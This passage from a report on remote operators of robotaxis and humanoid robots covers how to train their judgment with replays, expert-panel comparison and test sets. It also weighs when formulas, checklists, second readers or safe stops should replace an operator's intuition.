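A company that gives its operators more feedback by confirming every routine answer may therefore also teach them that rare failures hardly ever happen. Inserting known failures and giving feedback on them would counteract this. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing different studies, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate the shift.

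### Test sets for mammogram readers

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer practise on collections of past cases. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian set of 60 cases, with 20 cancers confirmed by biopsy and 40 normal cases confirmed by a clear screening two years later. Readers mark any cancer they see and rate their confidence. They then receive their scores, a comparison with other readers, and the true location of each cancer, according to *Radiologist Self-training*. Robot companies that build similar sets should check their ordinary cases just as carefully, because operators would learn to overlook any failure mislabelled as ordinary.

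*Look how far we have come*, a review of the Australian programme, reports that 83% of radiologists who regularly used the sets, and all of the trainees, became better at locating cancers. It says the share they located increased "from 20% to 31%", which probably means by 20–31%, because one group in *Radiologist Self-training* already located about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to real patients. The review cites a 2022 study in which radiologists who improved on the test sets also tended to do better in audits of their screening work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* also links test-set results to readers' later progress. Neither finding proves that the practice caused the improvement, because keen radiologists may practise more and improve anyway.

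These radiologists also get much better feedback on their real work than most remote operators seem to. BreastScreen Australia sends them the results of all biopsies every month. Every three months, each receives a report that includes how many cancers they found and how many they missed. The test sets therefore supplement feedback the radiologists already get, and might achieve less in a job that provides little.

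Companies can also design a set to correct a particular weakness. After earlier research showed that a group of radiologists mostly missed tumours with a spiky outline, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, tested such a set with immediate feedback. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, report on a British set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls, in which women are called back for tests they don't need. Among the 317 readers who took regular test sets both before and after it, recalls fell significantly. Recalls would also fall if readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone, so the drop is an improvement only if they kept finding the cancers.

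### Comparing answers with a panel's

Sometimes nobody can establish which decision would have turned out best. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a form of training for such cases, now called ShadowBox. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, explain how it works:

1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
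2. At each one, she ranks a few options, such as what to do, which cues to watch or what information to seek, and writes down her reasons.
3. She then sees how a panel of experts ranked the options, and why.
4. She compares their reasons with hers and notes what they noticed that she had missed.

The experts do this work in advance, so one panel can train any number of people. Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who each completed four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 officers who had been seeing the panel's answers averaged 86.9 for agreement with the panel, while the other 15 averaged 73.6.

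Klein and Borders adapted the method to teach Marines how to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. The Marines worked alone through four scenarios in about three hours. In the last one, the 29 who saw the panel's answers chose its preferred option 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the 31 who did not. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Of the 29 who received feedback, 20 improved between the first scenario and the last and eight got worse, but individual scores were imprecise because each scenario had only three or four decision points.

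In a second study, 30 soldiers used the same scenarios on tablets, and their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58% in under an hour. That study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the format.

Both studies measured whether people came to agree with the panel. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five, whose answers did not reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. They had to explain to the Marines why the remaining three counted as experts, because the Marines expected an expert to put security first. In these studies, people quickly learned to answer more like a chosen panel, but Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this affects performance on the job. Both researchers have ties to the company ShadowBox, so an independent test would be valuable.

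A video version may suit remote operators better than written scenarios. The trainee stops the video by clicking on anything that seems important, then explains why it does. Afterwards she compares the time and place of her clicks with the experts'. A new operator might find, for instance, that experienced colleagues checked a bus's stop arm while she was watching the traffic. This would help her learn where to look, even if her colleagues could not have described what they do.

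### What robot companies provide

In their letters to Senator Markey, the seven vehicle companies describe the following training:

| Company | Training and practice |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments |
| May Mobility | Several days of initial training, interactive simulations, then supervised work with vehicles, first off public roads and then on them |
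| Motional | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work, followed by regular training |
| Nuro | Structured qualification programmes |
| Tesla | Classroom and in-car training, then simulations of real-world cases, which operators must pass |
| Waymo | Simulation with playback of real recorded events, a test for each type of request, and recertification every six months |
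| Zoox | Initial training, and more when its tools change or its service area grows |

May Mobility comes closest to turning its operators' mistakes into practice, because it simulates sessions they handled badly. The whole team could learn from one person's mistake if every operator used these simulations, but the letter does not say whether every operator does. The method also works only if somebody notices the mistake.

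Waymo's playback of recorded events is a form of replay, but McNamara does not say how many events an agent sees, how many of them involve rare failures, or how the company establishes the right answers. Motional's training lasts 60 days, but that does not show how many failures a trainee handles. Recertification every six months is as frequent as the British mammogram sets, but its value is hard to judge without knowing what is in the test.

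Waymo also had an outside organisation, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a Waymo centre and confirmed that the company's practices met the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. The audit is good evidence that Waymo carries out the training it describes, but it did not establish that agents judge cases better after the training.

None of the seven letters reports a measured gain in judgment. The companies may have such results and treat them as confidential, as they do much else. A company without results could randomly choose half its operators to start on replays three months before the others, then test everyone just before the second half begins.

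### Ten cases a week

A modest programme of replays could give operators far more practice with rare failures than their live work does. Suppose each operator works through 10 replays a week for 50 weeks, or 500 a year, with half showing ordinary requests and the other half split equally among 20 rare kinds of failure. Each operator would see each rare kind 12 or 13 times a year. In the earlier estimate for Waymo, each operator saw a failure that happens once per million miles about 0.7 times a year, so the replays would provide about 18 times as many cases.

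At three minutes per replay, this takes each operator half an hour a week. For a staff of 294, that is 147 hours a week, or fewer than four full-time jobs. Someone also has to choose the recordings and confirm the answers, but all the operators can use the same cases. If each case takes two hours to prepare, 500 cases a year take 1,000 hours, about half of one person's time.

The supply of recordings is a tighter constraint. A failure that occurs once per 10 million miles would give Waymo about 21 recordings a year, enough for the 12 or 13 replays and a few for testing. If a failure has happened only three times, operators would soon recognise the individual recordings, so engineers would have to create variations in a simulator.

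Research on spaced and mixed practice suggests that ten mixed cases a week should also work better than a day of 250 rare failures twice a year. But nobody knows how many replays an operator needs. Twelve a year may be plenty for a distinctive failure but far too few for telling apart two causes that look almost the same. As test results come in, the company can shift the mix toward the failures that operators still confuse.

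### Where artificial cases mislead

A library of recordings contains only failures that the company already knows about, and practice with these may not help operators with other failures. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, a T and an O. When all the inserted cases contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often in the inserted cases. Letters are much simpler than street scenes, and Becker and colleagues think varied examples from a broad category might have wider benefits, but this still needs testing.

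Noticing unfamiliar cases is particularly hard to practise, because a failure becomes familiar once it is in the library of replays. A company could hold back a few kinds of failure and insert them later to see whether operators recognise that something is new, but it could do this only once or twice with each kind.

Updates also make recordings obsolete. If Motional had built a library of recordings to match its 2022 requests, its operators would now spend nine-tenths of their practice on static obstacles, which rarely cause requests any more. Recordings that test only whether operators can read a scene stay useful longer, since a school bus's extended stop arm means the same thing after an update. Recordings that teach operators to predict or diagnose the robot's behaviour need checking after every major change. Zoox sensibly gives extra training when its tools change, but operators may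 also need new practice when the way the vehicle drives changes.

Practice with many rare failures can also make operators too ready to report them. In the earlier test example, one operator had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while her colleague had rates of 95% and 20%. Suppose practice moved the first operator to her colleague's rates. In 100,000 live requests that include 100 rare failures, she would catch 15 more failures and raise 14,985 more false alarms, about 1,000 for each extra failure caught. The company should tell operators how common each failure is in live requests and check their false alarm rates at work as well as in practice.

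Operators can learn false lessons about the robot from a simulator. If a simulated car accepts suggested paths more readily than the real one, an operator will overestimate how often the real car will accept hers. Engineers can look for such errors by replaying past events in the simulator and comparing the results with what happened.

A panel can be wrong too, especially about a failure its members have seen only once or twice, and training will then spread the mistake to everyone. The engineers who confirmed the cause of a failure can better say what the correct answer was, and experienced operators can help explain which signs of the failure were visible on the screen.

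## Choosing what decides when intuition cannot be trusted

Training leaves gaps because some failures are too new for a company to have recordings of them, and requests keep arriving while operators are still learning. In these cases, the company needs something other than an operator's first impression to decide what the robot does. It can use a statistical rule, a checklist, a second opinion or more time, or it can keep the robot in a safe state until someone finds out more.

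### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making predictions from information. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes after discussing it with others. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the prediction.

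Kahneman and Klein summarise a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing predictions from simple formulas with those of experts, mostly clinical psychologists. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians ignored how common each outcome was.

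A much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula did better in 63 of them, the expert did better in 8, and the two tied in the other 65. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experts did at least as well as the formula in more than half the studies, but a company may still prefer the formula in a tie because it is cheaper to use.

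Kahneman and Klein don't take these results as proof that experts are incompetent. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. The studies also found no cases of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula had used. The review left out non-human outcomes such as the weather, so it offers no direct evidence about robots.

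### Why a copy can beat the original

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how much inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely 861 patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores that reproduced that person's ratings as closely as possible. He built these formulas without using the true diagnoses, yet 86% of them matched the diagnoses better than the clinicians they copied did.

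| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the true diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |

Clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives it the same rating. In the lens model equation, the formula's consistency (R_s) is therefore 1 and the term for unmodelled knowledge (C) drops out, leaving an accuracy of G·R_e. With the average G of 0.68 for Goldberg's clinicians and an R_e of 0.46, the formula's accuracy is 0.31. The clinicians' consistency of 0.77 would on its own have lowered this to 0.24, but their unmodelled knowledge made up for more than half of the loss.

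The same calculation shows when a robot company should use a formula that copies an operator. The operator whose accuracy was 0.73 in the earlier example used no knowledge that the analyst had left out, so a formula that copied her would reach 0.81. Her colleague reached 0.52 because he did use such knowledge. A formula that copied him would lose it and reach only 0.36.

A formula that copies judges also repeats the mistakes they share. If operators wrongly believe that passing traffic means a school bus has its signals off, the formula will apply that belief every time. Still, the method suits companies that rarely learn how decisions turned out, because it needs only the judgments. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes classes such copies as improper models, whose weights come from a source such as intuition and are not optimal.

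### When a formula will work

According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas clearly outperform people in two settings. In the first, validity is so low that people struggle to find the weak cues and use them consistently. In the second, validity is so high that people make almost no errors except through lapses of attention. Automatic trains at airports are an example of the second. Lenders now use formulas to decide on most personal loans. Few borrowers default, and it's hard to predict which ones will, but lenders have plenty of past loans to learn from.

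Kahneman and Klein also list five conditions for building and using a formula. A new kind of robot failure can break all of them:

| Condition | Problem with a new failure |
|---|---|
| The analyst is confident that the list of variables is adequate | The important sign may be one that nobody thought to record |
| There is a reliable outcome to measure | Engineers may not yet know what the right answer would have been |
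| There is a body of similar cases | There are few or none |
| The benefits justify the cost | Nobody knows whether the failure will happen again |
| Changing conditions are unlikely to make the formula obsolete | The next software update may change how the robot fails |

Apart from cost, these are close to the conditions for intuition, so the formula is also unlikely to work for a failure that is too new for an operator to recognise.

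Goldberg's results suggest roughly how many cases a formula needs. For patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics, he built formulas on 66 cases and tested them on the rest. Of these formulas, 97% beat their clinicians, compared with 62% of those built on only 33 cases. Waymo would need about a year and a half to collect even 33 cases of a failure that happens once per 10 million miles.

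A formula's great advantage over an operator is that it can use data from every case in the fleet. Formulas are therefore most useful for failures that are rare for each operator but fairly common across the fleet, such as one that happens once per million miles at Waymo.

When something new happens, the formula still produces a number, and the number may look normal. Failure detectors that react to unusual scenes can help, but they also raise many false alarms. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgment and to watch for changes in the conditions where it is used. They also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, a problem known as automation bias. A company that relies on operators to catch a formula's mistakes should test whether they do by occasionally inserting recorded cases that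 the formula gets wrong.

### Checklists

A checklist can stop an operator from skipping a step she already knows, and software can enforce some of the items. Tesla, for example, told Senator Markey in a letter that its system verifies the connection quality and the car's health before it accepts remote commands.

Klein and Kahneman disagree about checklists only for ambiguous situations. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that he supports them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. Kahneman would use them more widely because a checklist can curb overconfidence even when it can't prevent every error. For company boards, he had in mind a checklist about process, with questions such as whether the information came from more than one source.

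Klein's objection applies to an item on a remote operator's list such as "if the road is closed, find another route", because deciding whether the road is closed may be the hard part. It applies less to "have you seen the bus's stop arm clearly?", which directs her attention to something specific. Neither kind of item will help with a danger that nobody thought to put on the list.

Checklists also take time. Ten seconds on each of 100,000 requests adds up to 278 hours, and people who go through the same list all day may start ticking boxes without looking. A company should therefore keep the list short and use it only where a mistake could hurt someone.

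### Second readers

A second operator can catch the first one's lapses. In Goldberg's study, averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35, but he called this extremely inefficient because everyone had to judge every case. Based on his figures, and assuming the clinicians were interchangeable, averaging two of them would have reached about 0.31, which is no better than the formula and takes twice the work.

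A second reader helps most when the two operators make different mistakes. Suppose each operator gets 200 of every 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4. But if half of each operator's mistakes come from images that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong on about 101. A second reader who looks at the same poor image adds little, so the company should give her another camera view if there is one.

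She also shouldn't see the first answer. Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimate the number of coins in a jar. When they estimate separately, the average gets more accurate as more people take part. When they hear one another's estimates, the first one influences the rest, so the errors no longer cancel out.

The company must also decide what happens when two readers disagree. It can ask a third person or take the more cautious answer, but both take time. On a busy evening, a queue of disagreements could hold up other robots.

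### Specialists and slower thinking

Passing a request to a specialist makes sense if she has seen many more cases of that kind, or has logs and tools that the first operator lacks. If nobody in the company has seen the failure before, her experience may not help her recognise it. An engineer who knows how the robot works may then be more useful, because he can reason about possible causes.

Escalating a case means waiting for the specialist and taking her time away from other cases. Fixed triggers can catch some cases that operators fail to escalate. Under one trigger described in Waymo's letter, operators must escalate when the connection is significantly delayed.

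Slower deliberation is simpler to arrange. It helps an operator who had the facts and answered too quickly, but not one whose screen doesn't show the cause of the problem.

Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition, but he didn't mean that pressure makes intuition more accurate. Often an operator is in a hurry only because other requests are waiting, and the company can do something about that. Zoox's letter says it monitors how busy its operators are and will bring in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Zoox loses some trips this way, but its operators get time to think.

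### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping allows time for all the other checks. If Motional's staff can't resolve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped in what the company calls a minimum risk condition, and Motional may send someone to it. On a quiet street, this mainly delays a passenger, blocks some traffic and takes up a crew's time.

Suppose a car has stopped in a live lane on a fast road, where the chance of another vehicle hitting it is 1 in 10,000 for every minute it stays there. If a crew needs 20 minutes to arrive, waiting carries a risk of about 1 in 500. If guiding the car onto the shoulder has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a crash, moving it at once is four times safer. On a quiet street where the risk is 1 in a million per minute, the same wait carries a risk of only 1 in 50,000, so the car should stay where it is.

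These figures are invented, but the comparison also shows that checking adds risk. In the fast lane, spending two minutes finding a second reader adds a risk of 1 in 5,000. The delay is worthwhile only if her advice reduces the risk of the move by more than that. A ten-second look at another camera adds just 1 in 60,000.

Tesla says it lets its operators drive as a last resort for a similar reason, so that they can promptly move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for emergency services or Tesla's own staff. But the operator then has to make a rare and difficult manoeuvre over a delayed video link, so practice in a simulator is very important.

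A humanoid robot holding a load poses a similar problem. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall on someone. If it freezes with its motors running, its grip may slip or its battery may run down. It can safely stand still for a while with an empty laundry basket, but not with a pan of hot oil.

Companies should therefore decide in advance what counts as a safe state in each situation and test whether the robot can reach it. A humanoid carrying a load, for instance, might lower it onto the nearest clear surface. Klein's "premortem" method could improve such plans. Before adopting a plan, the team imagines that it has failed disastrously, and everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons why. For example, someone might write that the nearest clear surface could be a hot stove.

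### Intuition as an alarm

An operator may still have a strong feeling about a case when the company has no reason to trust her intuition. Klein would have her look for reasons the feeling might be wrong rather than facts that confirm it. He also believes that quick impressions help people decide what information is relevant, and that techniques for reducing errors can get in the way of insight.

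Kahneman would rather delay the intuitive impression, because he worries that people who settle on a figure early, such as a price for a company, give it too much weight afterwards. He recommends breaking a problem into parts and judging each one separately. An operator could say whether a bus is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether its stop arm is out before anyone asks her if the car may go.

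Kahneman's approach works well when the company knows which facts matter, since answering three short questions takes little time. Klein's is better when something seems wrong but isn't on any list, as with the fire officer who noticed that the burning house was too quiet. A company can use both by letting an operator stop the robot whenever she feels uneasy and requiring her to answer the questions before she sends it on. Where stopping is dangerous, she should trigger the prepared safe manoeuvre instead.

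The usefulness of such alarms depends on how quickly they can be checked. The operator in the earlier test example would make 5,075 reports in 100,000 requests, nearly all of them false alarms. Checking them all would take about 14 hours if a colleague spent ten seconds on each, but more than 400 hours if a specialist spent five minutes on each. The company could use the short check first and send the specialist only the cases that remain doubtful.

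An operator's sense that everything is normal deserves much less trust than a sense that something is wrong. The operator may not know what to look for, so the company shouldn't skip a check it would otherwise make just because the operator feels no unease.

### What should decide each judgment

The table below puts these choices together. It assumes that the robot can safely wait.

| Judgment | Her intuition can decide if | Otherwise, use |
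|---|---|---|
| Reading the scene | The view is clear, and she has done well on tests with similar scenes | Separate factual questions, then a second reader with another view; if doubt remains, the cautious answer |
| Predicting what the robot will do next | She has done well on a test with the current software | The robot's displayed plan, or a formula based on recent fleet records |
| Diagnosing why it failed | The causes look different on screen, and she has learned from many confirmed cases | Logs and sensor readings, or a formula if there are enough cases; if not, leave the cause open |
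| Choosing a recovery | The failure is familiar, she has done well on tests of recoveries for it, and a mistake would be easy to undo | A tested procedure, or a specialist if a mistake could cause injury |
| Noticing that a case is unfamiliar | She feels that something is wrong, which is enough to start a check | Fixed triggers for escalation, even when she feels sure |

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi has stopped behind a utility van on a quiet street, and a cable hangs low over the other lane. The car requests approval to pass the van in that lane.

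Suppose a humanoid robot carrying a pot of hot soup to the table has stopped halfway, and the pot is tilting in its hands. There is an empty worktop next to the robot, and the company updated its software last week.

| Judgment | The robotaxi | The humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scene | She recognises the van, but neither she nor a second reader can tell whether the cable is live, so they assume it is | She sees the tilting pot and the clear worktop, and quickly checks the other cameras for people nearby |
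| Predicting what the robot will do next | The displayed path runs under the cable | She has not been tested on the new software, so she checks the displayed plan before the arms move |
| Diagnosing why it failed | She doesn't need to know why the car asked | She leaves the cause to the engineers |
| Choosing a recovery | She rejects the path and keeps the car where it is while a specialist looks for another route | She starts the tested routine for setting down a load |
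| Noticing that a case is unfamiliar | She has never seen a hanging cable in a request, so she escalates | She reports anything odd once the pot is down |

The robotaxi can wait ten minutes for a specialist, but the humanoid may spill the soup within seconds, so its operator has to rely on her quick reading of the kitchen. That is reasonable because she has spent years in kitchens, but she has no similar experience of what makes this robot's grip slip. If she wrongly guesses that it only needs to squeeze harder and lets it continue to the table, it could drop the pot.
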